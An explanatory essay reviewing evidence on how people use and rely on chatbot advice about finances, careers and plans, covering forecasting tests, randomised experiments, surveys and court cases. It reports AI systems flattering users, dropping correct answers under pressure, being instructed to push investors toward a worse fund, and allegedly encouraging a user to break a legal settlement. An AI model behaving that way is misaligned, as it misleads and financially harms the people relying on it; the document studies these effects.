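Suppose a model has memorised what happened to 40% of the companies in a test and guesses the rest at random, with a 50% chance of being right each time. It will score about 70% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but its accuracy on new companies would be 50%. A tester can estimate accuracy on new companies with *s* = (*a* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), where *a* is the test score and *m* is the share of outcomes memorised. However, *m* is hard to measure, because an outcome can influence a model's answers even if the model can't reproduce it when asked.

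Removing names is one way to make it harder for a model to recall the person it is judging. VCBench uses 4,500 anonymised founder profiles, partly for this reason and partly to protect the founders' privacy. But an unusual career can identify someone without a name. A founder who left a famous university, worked at a rocket company and sold a payments business may be the only person with that history. The tester can remove or blur such details, but then the model has less information to judge.

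Using later cases is a stronger defence. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on a 2025 snapshot of the literature, then compared these with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. This works fully only if the model's training ended before the outcomes appeared and the model cannot search the web for them.

The models took up many of the same topics and methods as the scientists but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success, so a well-presented plan from a chatbot may be no more likely to succeed than a clumsy one. Scoring ideas by whether they match other scientists' choices doesn't show whether they are right, and it penalises good ideas that nobody else had. But the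 experts gave their lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, so these were mostly not overlooked opportunities.

Testing a model on later cases also means waiting for the results. If researchers want to know which bakeries survive for five years, the model they tested will be five years old when they find out. Users can avoid the wait by asking about the past, but those tests can mislead them. If the couple test a chatbot by asking which funds looked good in 2019, its answers may impress them only because its training data included how those funds performed afterwards, which would not show that it can judge funds for next year.

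### What an objection can still offer

None of these tests gives the baker a good reason to drop her plan because a chatbot predicts it will fail. But a critique usually also includes objections that don't depend on knowing the future.

Suppose someone planning to open a bakery has $45,000 in savings and expects to spend $5,000 a month, so the money will last nine months. One objection in the model's feedback is that she has also budgeted $20,000 of this for ovens. She can check this in a minute. If it is true, the remaining $25,000 will last only five months. The objection is worth acting on even if the model's forecasts about bakeries are no better than guessing.

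A claim that she has omitted a cost takes a little longer to check. If the model lists insurance as missing, she can look for it in her spreadsheet and ask an insurer for a price. If it lists a certain licence as a city requirement, she can look on the city's website, and a false alarm will waste ten minutes.

The disagreements among the TASTE researchers suggest that such objections can be useful even to experts. In the discussions Baig and colleagues analysed, 17% of the disagreements came from one person misreading the proposal and 9% from someone not knowing about relevant earlier work. Pointing to the right sentence or paper could settle those. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what mattered. A model can state its own expectation in such cases, but it can't point to a fact that would settle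 them.

Sometimes the baker can turn a prediction, such as "There won't be enough customers", into something she can check. If rent, wages and other fixed costs come to $9,000 a month and each sale brings in $3 after ingredients, she needs 3,000 sales a month to break even, or 120 a day if she opens 25 days. To judge whether that is likely, she can count the people who pass the shop, ask the owner of a similar bakery in another town about their sales, or run a market stall for a few weekends. This way, she can use the model's doubt about customers to decide what to find out before she resigns from her job.

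No test described here shows that a model can predict whether the couple's fund will beat other funds. But if the model flags a fee of 2% a year, they can likewise confirm it in the fund's documents and work out what it costs. Over 20 years, $60,000 would grow to about $159,000 at 5% a year before fees, but to about $108,000 at the 3% left after the fee.

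## Randomised experiments with people who receive the advice

The accuracy of an objection matters only if the objection affects what people do. A warning about the fund's 2% fee, whether correct or false, makes no difference to the couple with $60,000 if they buy the fund anyway. To measure the effect of advice, researchers randomly assign people to receive it or not. A later difference between the groups then comes from the advice, not from the kind of person who asks a chatbot for help.

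Many of these experiments show that AI advice changes what people choose, but this doesn't show that they rely on it too much. A chatbot that talks someone out of a bad fund has helped them. To distinguish over-reliance from helpful persuasion, researchers need to test choices that have a right answer, and few financial choices have an answer that is right for everybody.

### Two funds, one of them always worse

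Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, set up such a choice at the University of Bayreuth in Germany. Their two funds track the same invented share index, so they differ only in their fees. Each fund charges a fixed fee for every purchase and takes a percentage of the final value. Fund A has the lower purchase fee, and fund B takes the smaller percentage. For almost any amount invested, one fund pays out more however the index moves. The other fund is a *dominated option*, which leaves the saver worse off than an available alternative whatever happens.

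Suppose a saver pays in *x* every year. Fund A charges *a* per purchase and a share *p* at the end, and fund B charges *b* and *q*. Let *G* be what one unit invested every year has grown to by the end. The saver then receives (*x* − *a*)(1 − *p*)*G* from fund A and (*x* − *b*)(1 − *q*)*G* from fund B. Since both funds track the same index, *G* is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. Fund A is better when

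(*x* − *a*)(1 − *p*) > (*x* − *b*)(1 − *q*)

Solving for *x* gives

*x* < [*b*(1 − *q*) − *a*(1 − *p*)] / (*p* − *q*)

For example, if fund A costs 1 per purchase and 2% at the end, and fund B costs 2 per purchase and 1% at the end, the threshold is (1.98 − 0.98) / 0.01 = 100.

| Paid in each year | Fund A pays *G* times | Fund B pays *G* times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 49 × 0.98 = 48.02 | 48 × 0.99 = 47.52 |
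| 100 | 99 × 0.98 = 97.02 | 98 × 0.99 = 97.02 |
| 200 | 199 × 0.98 = 195.02 | 198 × 0.99 = 196.02 |

Fund A is therefore better below 100, and fund B is better above it. A crash would shrink both payouts in the same proportion, so even a very cautious saver has no reason to choose differently.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six rounds. Before seeing the fees, investors decided how much to put into a fund each round. One fund charged 2 units plus 9% of the amount invested, and the other charged 6 units plus 3%, so the second fund was cheaper above a threshold of about 67 units.

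Before choosing a fund, most investors exchanged messages with an adviser. The adviser was a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the same chatbot presented as their bank's, or another participant. A random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that fund, as did the participant who played the bank in the bank version. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly for 99% of 1,000 amounts. Its bad advice in the experiment therefore came from its instructions, not from inability to do the sums.

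Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. This table gives the share who did so after advice:

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Lay advisers shifted choices in the same directions, but clearly less. The comparison with professionals is weaker because only 200 investors talked to one, and the researchers relied on the advisers' own statements that they gave advice for a living. When these professionals promoted the worse fund, they cut correct choices by nearly as much as the chatbots did, and the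 difference was not statistically significant.

Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but participants followed it just as readily. But the disclosure was vague. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would trigger it, so they could not tell which recommendation to suspect. A notice that the bank earned more from the fund the chatbot was recommending might have made them more sceptical, but the experiment did not test one.

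Investors who received bad advice also had little sense that anything was wrong. On a five-point scale, participants rated the neutral chatbot 3.75 for satisfaction when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

It is less clear why the chatbot was more persuasive than people. Most investors sent only one message, so longer conversations do not explain it. The chatbot mentioned fees in 91% of conversations and human advisers in 81%, but differences in the types of argument accounted for almost none of the gap. GPT-5 mini also rated the transcripts for persuasiveness without being told which advisers were human. The AI conversations averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human ones 4.7. These scores accounted for much of the gap. GPT-5 mini was partly rating its own writing, but a repeat with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors also knew whether they were talking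 to an AI, which may have affected the result.

Under the experiment's payment rules, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so investors had little reason to check the advice. The couple would have much more reason to do the calculation themselves, but it would be harder because they would have more funds and more kinds of fee to compare.

### How accurate a persuasive chatbot has to be

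These results make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before people are better off with it. If a share *r* of its recommendations is right, the share of investors who choose correctly is

87.2% × *r* + 34.4% × (1 − *r*)

When *r* is above about 55%, this exceeds the 63.7% who choose correctly on their own. But the average hides a large difference between investors who paid in at least 67 units, for whom fund B was better, and those who paid in less.

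| Investors | Correct alone | Correct after good advice | Correct after bad advice | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 55% |
| Paid in 67 or more | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 84% |
| Paid in less than 67 | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 21% |

Most investors without advice seem to have picked the fund with the lower final percentage, however much they were paying in. This rule of thumb was right for large amounts and wrong for small ones. People who paid in small amounts would have gained even from a chatbot that was usually wrong, because their own choices were wrong even more often. Those who paid in large amounts would have gained only from a very accurate one, because good advice could hardly improve their choices and bad advice roughly halved the share who chose correctly.

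The last column assumes that people would react to a chatbot's unintentional mistakes as they did to its deliberate promotion of the worse fund, and it applies only to this one choice. But it shows that whether people should rely on a chatbot depends on how well they would choose on their own as well as on the chatbot's accuracy.

### Which designs can detect over-reliance

Experiments differ in how much they can show about over-reliance:

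| What the researchers do | What they can find out |
| --- | --- |
| Ask people whether they followed the advice | How much influence people think it had, but not whether they were right to follow it |
| Give advice to some people and none to others, then score their decisions | Whether the advice helps on average, but not who followed bad advice |
| Also make the advice right for some people and wrong for others, at random | How much good advice helps and how much bad advice harms |
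| Also record what each person would choose before the advice | Who abandoned a right answer, and who kept a wrong one |

Greubel and colleagues randomised whether the advice was right or wrong but did not ask investors for a choice before they received it. If we assume that nobody moved against the advice, we can still roughly estimate how often it changed people's choices. The neutral chatbot's good advice swayed about 65% of the people who would have chosen the worse fund, and its bad advice swayed about 46% of those who would have chosen the better one. For lay advisers, who were other participants, the figures are 45% and 23%. People therefore resisted bad advice more than good advice, but the chatbot's bad advice swayed them twice as often as a lay adviser's did.

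Another way to detect over-reliance is to mix good and bad suggestions in one task. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered the earlier conversations. Afterwards, the participants listed unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered both plausible and impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted on average about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot did not, but not significantly more impossible ones.

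Counting only the total number of accepted suggestions would have made it seem that memory led people to over-rely on the AI. The separate counts suggest that memory mostly made them more open to good suggestions. The finding about plausible suggestions came from an exploratory analysis, so it may be a chance result. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study can show what memory adds but not how people would have done without AI.

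### What people say they followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure for how often people follow AI advice, but its trial cannot detect over-reliance. The trial recruited 2,302 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

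In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, so the high figure may largely reflect how easy the advice was to follow or how people answer such questions. The trial relied on people's own reports of what they did. Giving GPT-4o access to personal details raised the rate only slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Among people whose conversations turned to careers, the subject closest to the baker's plan to leave her job, 65% reported following the advice.

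An AI grader also rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes, and the researchers found no clear link between how high the stakes were and how often people followed the advice. They take this as a sign that people fail to adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But people chose their own topics, and those who got high-stakes advice may have differed from the rest in other ways. The advice may also have been sound, in which case following it was no error, even when the stakes were high. An AI filter flagged potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and a later review found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful.

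In the trial, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation than people who had discussed hobbies, and after two to three weeks there was no difference in well-being. People who followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The larger improvements may only mean that people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and feel better. Well-being after three weeks also doesn't show whether a career decision was wise, because the baker might feel wonderful three weeks after resigning and run out of money in the winter.

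### Correcting beliefs and confirming them

Some of the best evidence that a chatbot can improve people's thinking about money comes from three experiments in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026). Participants rated their agreement, from −100 to 100, with ten common misconceptions about subjects such as predicting the market, diversification and hidden costs. The researchers did not tell them that the statements were wrong. Participants then discussed the misconception they believed most strongly with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to correct it and supplied with finance professors' reasoning on each misconception.

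In the first experiment, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that the participants also discussed with a chatbot. The effect was still there ten days later. Beliefs mostly moved to around zero, so people became unsure of the misconception without rejecting it.

The second experiment tested whether the instruction to correct people was necessary. It divided 785 people among four groups. One group talked with the correcting chatbot, and another received a response from a chatbot instructed to discuss the belief but not to correct it. A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief, and the last only defined some financial terms. The correcting chatbot reduced belief by 49 points compared with the group that defined terms. Neither the other chatbot nor writing down reasons had a significant effect on average.

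Among people who defined terms, 10.8% ended up at least five points more convinced of the misconception, compared with about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons and 27.6% of those who got a response from the uninstructed chatbot. This harmful effect does not show up in the average. The chatbot group's average belief hardly differed from that of the people who defined terms, so others in the chatbot group must have become less convinced.

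This may be because GPT-4o's own answers were unreliable. When the researchers asked it five times how far it agreed with each statement, its average answer agreed with several of the misconceptions, and on some its answers switched between agreement and disagreement. An uninstructed chatbot could therefore endorse a misconception in one conversation and dispute it in another. Newer models may be more consistent. Sycophancy could also have contributed, because each participant began by explaining why the belief was convincing.

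The comparison between the two chatbots is not quite fair. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so some of its advantage may come from the length of the exchange. The researchers also excluded 24% of the people who used it, partly for sending too few relevant messages, but only 1% of those who used the uninstructed chatbot. If the excluded people were the least interested in changing their minds, the 49-point figure is too high.

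A third experiment varied how sophisticated the chatbot's arguments were. Arguments pitched at the participant's own level of financial knowledge reduced belief by about 54 points. The reduction was about 29 points smaller for arguments pitched well below that level, which people also found less convincing. Arguments pitched above it worked as well as matched ones. This is slightly worrying for critiques of plans, because an argument the reader only partly understands is harder to check but seems to persuade just as well.

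In these experiments there was always something to correct, and the researchers had told the chatbot what it was. They never instructed it to argue against a true belief, so the experiments do not show how many people it would have persuaded to give one up. The fund experiment suggests that the number could be large. The results therefore do not establish that people should tell a chatbot to prove them wrong.

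People can also steer a chatbot towards the answer they want. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) asked 374 people to make an investment decision with a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. They seemed to find investing easier and felt more confident about their choices.

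Entering the stock market suits some people and not others, so this result shows that the chatbot influenced people, but not that they over-relied on it. Greater confidence is also hard to interpret without evidence that their choices improved.

The same experiment gives a clearer reason for concern, because participants with a chatbot were able to confirm and strengthen beliefs that the researchers had induced. Damm and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the chatbot is not biased, because users can word their requests so that it validates what they want to believe. If the couple ask a chatbot why their fund is a good choice, they may get only correct facts and still understand the risks less well afterwards.

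### Good information in a worse form

Correct advice can also fail because people don't read enough of it. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots run by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of 241 financial terms, and the regulator's staff rated the definitions. Depending on the model and the prompt, 82% to 96% of the accuracy ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The instruction to write for an eight-year-old caused some odd errors. One definition compared an annuity to a birthday cake spread over time, and another implied that the money on a debit card was magic.

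The second pilot tested whether AI-written guidance helps people make a decision. Researchers asked 9,305 adults to choose a savings account for an invented person who could save £200 a month, did not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. A regular saver was the right choice among the four types of account. Some participants read questions and answers written by people, some could also open a chatbot, and some had only the chatbot. The chatbot was a simulation that displayed text a language model had written and staff had checked in advance. Participants could click on three follow-up questions but could not type their own.

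| Guidance | Chose the right account |
| --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | 49% |
| Questions and answers, plus the chatbot | 48% |
| Chatbot only | 37% |

The staff had checked the chatbot's text for accuracy, so false information is an unlikely cause of the 12-point drop. Some of the drop came from the 26% of people with only the chatbot who did not open it. If they guessed among the four accounts and the rest did as well as readers of the questions and answers, the overall rate of correct choices would be about 43%, which would account for roughly half of the drop. The format or wording probably explains some of the rest, since even people who clicked on at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time.

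People who had only the chatbot still answered 83% of the questions about savings accounts correctly, compared with 85% for readers of the questions and answers. They understood the facts almost as well but were worse at applying them to the person in the example. A similar problem could arise with a lease if the tenant reads a clear explanation of early-termination clauses but doesn't connect it with his employer's plans to move him.

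A live chatbot might lead to better decisions, because it can answer a person's own questions and recommend an account. The pilot's chatbot had instructions not to give financial advice. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well people would decide with today's chatbots, but it shows that accurate text from a language model can lead to worse decisions than an ordinary web page.

### Approval as a measure of quality

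People who had access to the regulator's chatbot made worse choices but were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. Satisfaction surveys can therefore make a source of advice look better than it is.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined the same problem with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and one had no special instructions. All four answered neutral general-knowledge questions about equally well. The researchers then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about policies such as a four-day working week and rated that version on a five-point scale.

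| Version | Correct under pressure | People's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Respect 3.66, satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | Not significantly different from the version without instructions |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | Respect 4.47; not significantly different from the version without instructions |

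The most accurate version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. These ratings came from discussions of opinions, where there was mostly no right answer, so they don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The version that put accuracy first may also have had a colder tone. Making the model more agreeable than usual didn't raise approval further, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite agreeable.

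In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, received feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. This is one of the few experiments in which people received AI feedback on their own work. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to each draft, compared with 7 for the mildly agreeable version. But according to an AI grader, the emails improved by a similar amount in all four groups, about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

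So agreeable feedback did no measurable harm to a short complaint about headphones or noisy neighbours. But such emails have few serious flaws, while a bakery plan may contain one that outweighs everything else. The baker would learn little about the quality of the feedback from how respectful it felt. Participants in the Bayreuth experiment rated good advice slightly higher than bad, but the difference was far too small for one investor to notice.

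### Small businesses in Kenya

All of these experiments measured beliefs, ratings or decisions with little money at stake. A five-month field trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs measured what happened to real businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, an early version of the work, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe choosing at random which owners would have access to an AI business assistant built on GPT-4. Unlike owners' accounts of losses they blame on AI, a trial like this shows how similar businesses did without the assistant.

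The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain.

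The weaker owners asked much the same questions as the stronger ones and received much the same advice, but the two groups differed in which advice they put into practice. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research in the field, the stronger owners were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, while the weaker ones more often followed generic recommendations. In a summary for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis, Clarke and colleagues attribute the losses to owners lacking the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice.

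That explanation is plausible but less certain than the results, because the researchers randomised access to the assistant, not which suggestions the owners followed. Weaker businesses may also have had less money to carry out a specific suggestion properly, or been less able to survive a failed experiment. The assistant used GPT-4, which is now old. A newer model might give fewer generic suggestions, but it would still rely on the owner to describe the business and choose among its ideas.

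A difference in the tasks may explain why this result seems to be the reverse of the fund experiment, where the people who chose worst alone gained the most from good advice. The fund adviser gave one recommendation, and investors only had to accept or reject it. The Kenyan owners had to choose among many suggestions of mixed quality, which is closer to using a list of objections to a plan. Someone who chooses poorly without help may also choose poorly from such a list.

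The trial is therefore the best available evidence that whether people act on advice that fits their own case affects their income. "Spend more on advertising" would suit almost any bakery, and it costs money straight away. "Your rye loaf sells out by nine, so bake more of it" depends on a particular bakery's sales, and the owner can try it for a week with some extra flour. Someone who has not yet opened her business has no past results to show which group of owners she resembles. Starting with suggestions that are specific, cheap and easy to reverse would at least limit the damage if she judged the chatbot's advice poorly.

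## Surveys, records of use and reported losses

Surveys and AI companies' records of conversations can help show how many people ask for AI advice in ordinary life and what they want to know, which the Kenyan trial can't. Surveys, court records and news reports also contain accounts of people who regretted acting on a chatbot's advice.

### How many people ask, and why

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for their finances vary. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that 40% of 4,000 people surveyed by the data company J.D. Power had turned to AI for help with their finances in the previous three months. J.D. Power put the share at 51% in July 2025, when it asked about "financial advice or information" over the same length of time. Scottish Financial News' *Over 28 million adults now using AI tools* reports that Lloyds Banking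 Group found 56% of UK adults, about 28.8 million people, had used AI to help manage their money in the past year.

Other surveys found much less use. Morga (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI. El Issa and Renter, in *Data*, describe a June 2026 poll for the personal finance company NerdWallet, in which 26% of US adults had at some point asked a chatbot about their finances. That share should be higher than the share who did so in the last three months, so it is hard to reconcile with J.D. Power's 40%. The pollsters may have reached different kinds of people, or "help with finances" may cover more than questions to a chatbot. Even the lower figures amount to tens of millions of people.

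Walt Williams of the ABA Banking Journal reports that the most common subjects in J.D. Power's July 2025 survey were savings strategies (45%) and credit scores or credit cards (41%), with investing at 36%. MoneyAge's *28 million adults using AI tools for managing money* reports that 39% of the British users had asked about planning for the future, such as pensions, 37% about investments and 26% about managing debt. The couple's question about their fund is therefore ordinary. But these categories don't separate people who want criticism of a plan from people who want ideas for one.

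Half of the chatbot users in the NerdWallet poll said they wanted a quick answer, and 28% wanted an answer without judgment. Fewer said that a chatbot was more affordable than a human expert (22%) or that they had no access to an expert (12%). According to Michigan Public, the largest group of users in the J.D. Power survey that produced the 40% figure were people somewhat over budget and in debt. They may have little money to pay an adviser or cover a mistake.

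### What Anthropic's records show

Survey answers depend on people's memories, but an AI company can examine the conversations themselves. Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of this group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. So people asked for guidance about money in roughly one conversation in 150.

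This count leaves out many relevant conversations, because Anthropic excluded requests for objective information. It would include "Should I sign this lease?" but not "What does clause 14 mean?" The baker's question would probably fall under careers, since Anthropic sorted each conversation by its most prominent topic.

An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. Pressure may have caused some of that difference, but people also pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude was more sycophantic than average.

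The 9% comes from a grader that checked whether Claude held its position, spoke frankly and gave no more praise than an idea deserved, so it is not an error rate. A frank answer with the wrong tax rate would have passed, and an overly harsh critique of a sound plan might have too. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on relationship advice. But Opus 4.7 often found fault with sound arguments when given a note asking for rigour, so less flattery does not guarantee better judgement.

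Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, but Anthropic doesn't report how many. On high-stakes subjects, including immigration and credit card debt, Anthropic found that Claude acknowledged its limits and recommended human guidance. That advice is sensible but does little for someone who can't afford a professional. The transcripts don't show what these users did next, or whom they would have asked without Claude.

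### What makes people trust financial advice

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a national survey of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of these, 73% had researched online, 35% had asked family, 32% had consulted a professional and 18% had used AI.

Kapadia and colleagues ran an experiment with 285 US adults to find out what makes such advice convincing. They wrote eight scenarios on subjects such as credit card debt, emergency savings and too much money in one stock. ChatGPT answered each scenario in a neutral, impersonal style. The researchers checked the answers and rewrote each by hand in two other styles, that of a financial planner and that of a member of an online community. All three versions had the same facts, main reasoning and recommendation.

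Each participant rated four pieces of advice. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some saw a false one and some saw none. The table gives the significant differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied overall:

| Comparison | Clear, well reasoned and relevant | Harmful or misleading | Source seems knowledgeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's style instead of AI style | +0.33 | −0.25 | +0.14 |
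| Community style instead of AI style | +0.22 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| "Expert" label instead of no label | +0.19 | none | +0.23 |
| "AI" label instead of no label | none | none | none |

So the AI's usual style lowered approval, but the label "AI" had no detectable effect. When participants later compared all three versions of one answer, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the community's and 24% the AI's. The planner's style led by a similar margin when the answers had no labels. Only 7% of participants said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

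Trust was most closely linked to how good people thought the advice was overall, and they were most likely to think it good if the source seemed knowledgeable. About half said acknowledging risks mattered to their ranking, but acknowledging risks had no separate link with trust once the researchers accounted for the other ratings.

The recommendation was the same in all three styles, so these differences in trust had little to do with whether it was right. A chatbot can easily write like a financial planner if its developer or the user asks it to, so a professional tone is no reason for the couple to give an objection more weight. The study measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and it included no bad advice for them to detect.

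The result also makes general questions about trust harder to interpret. Morga reports that only 3% of the adults in the Gallup survey trusted AI "a great deal" for managing money, but people who say they distrust AI may still find a particular answer persuasive.

### Surveys of losses

The best-known figure on financial harm comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans for Pearl.com. Of all respondents, 19% said they had lost more than $100 because of bad advice from AI, as did 27% of Gen Z adults. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) still cited the 19% figure in July 2026.

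It is unclear which group the 19% who reportedly lost money are a share of. *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI* (Kessel, 2025) applies the figure to people who took such advice in its headline, but to all Americans in its summary. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) reports that only 20% of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI. If 19% of all respondents lost money, nearly everyone who acted on the advice lost money. If the 19% applies only to those who acted, just under 4% of respondents lost money. The questions may have covered different periods, which would make the first reading less implausible.

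Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and Pearl did not ask how they had lost the money. If the couple put $60,000 into a sound, low-fee fund on a chatbot's advice and sold after it fell by 0.2%, they could truthfully report losing $120 after following that advice.

Pearl has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI answers backed by 12,000 human experts, according to FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren’t Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025). Lloyds, which reported that AI users saved an average of £399 a year, has the opposite interest. It has cited its survey while launching its own AI assistant, as Financial Reporter's *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant* describes. Neither company's figure compares AI users with similar people who asked an adviser, a relative or nobody, so it's impossible to tell whether the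 chatbot made people richer or poorer.

The NerdWallet poll is more useful because it also covered good results. About 27% of chatbot users had acted on the advice. Of these, 39% said the most recent advice they followed had improved their finances, 29% said it had hurt them and 32% said it had made no difference. Multiplying the shares (0.26 × 0.27 × 0.29) suggests that about 2% of US adults would report harm from their latest use, far below 19%. But the 29% comes from only about 134 people, so its margin of error is roughly eight percentage points, and the answers are people's own judgements.

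### Three people who acted on the advice

The most detailed record comes from a Delaware judge, Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, plus up to $250 million if the studio's games earned enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in control and let Krafton fire them only for specified misconduct. In May 2025, Krafton forecast that a new game would probably trigger a $191.8 million payment.

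Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, looked into firing the leaders. A colleague warned him that this would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". He also asked what to do if the two sides could not reach a deal, and ChatGPT wrote a strategy that included locking down the studio's access to its publishing platform. Krafton followed most of the strategy and fired the leaders. Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract and reinstated the studio's chief executive, but left damages to be decided later.

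Fortune (2026) presented the case as a cautionary tale about decisions made with AI. The ruling establishes that Krafton used ChatGPT's plan, but not that it would have honoured the contract without the plan, since Kim was already looking for a way out. ChatGPT's first answer was a reasonable objection that matched the colleague's warning, but Kim ignored both and asked for something else. He had deleted that first conversation, so its content is known only from a message he sent at the time.

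Much less is documented about a dispute over a disability claim. Graciela Dela Torre settled with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. According to *GPT, Esquire*, an account from Georgetown University, her lawyer later explained that she could not reopen the case. The insurer alleges, according to the Daily Journal, that she gave ChatGPT a letter from her lawyer and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and that it told her she was. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which a federal court denied in February 2025.

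In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to break the settlement and helped her file the motion. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports the insurer's claim that she later filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help, and OpenAI's reply that the complaint has no merit. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The settlement and the failed motion are matters of record, but Nippon's account of what ChatGPT told her is so far only an allegation. If it is true, ChatGPT sided with a client against a lawyer who was right, though legal responsibility for that is a separate question.

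Michigan Public describes a happier user, David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio. He asked ChatGPT whether to use a pay rise to pay off debt or put it into a Roth IRA, an American retirement account with tax advantages. ChatGPT suggested the Roth IRA, and he took the advice. He says having advice available at any time calms his anxiety about money. Whether the advice was good depends heavily on the interest rate on his debt, which Michigan Public doesn't mention.

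### Why reported harm does not give an error rate

To calculate an error rate, a researcher needs to know how many answers people received and which of them were wrong. Reports of harm provide neither number. Let *e* be the share of people who acted on wrong advice, among all who acted on a chatbot's advice. Let *d* be the share of that group who report harm, and *k* the share who report harm after acting on sound advice. Then

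reported harm = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*k*

The NerdWallet poll found that 29% of those who acted reported harm. Very different error rates could produce that figure, as these invented combinations show:

| Advice that was wrong (*e*) | Wrong advice reported as harmful (*d*) | Sound advice reported as harmful (*k*) | Reported harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 27% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 8% | 29% |
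| 80% | 35% | 5% | 29% |

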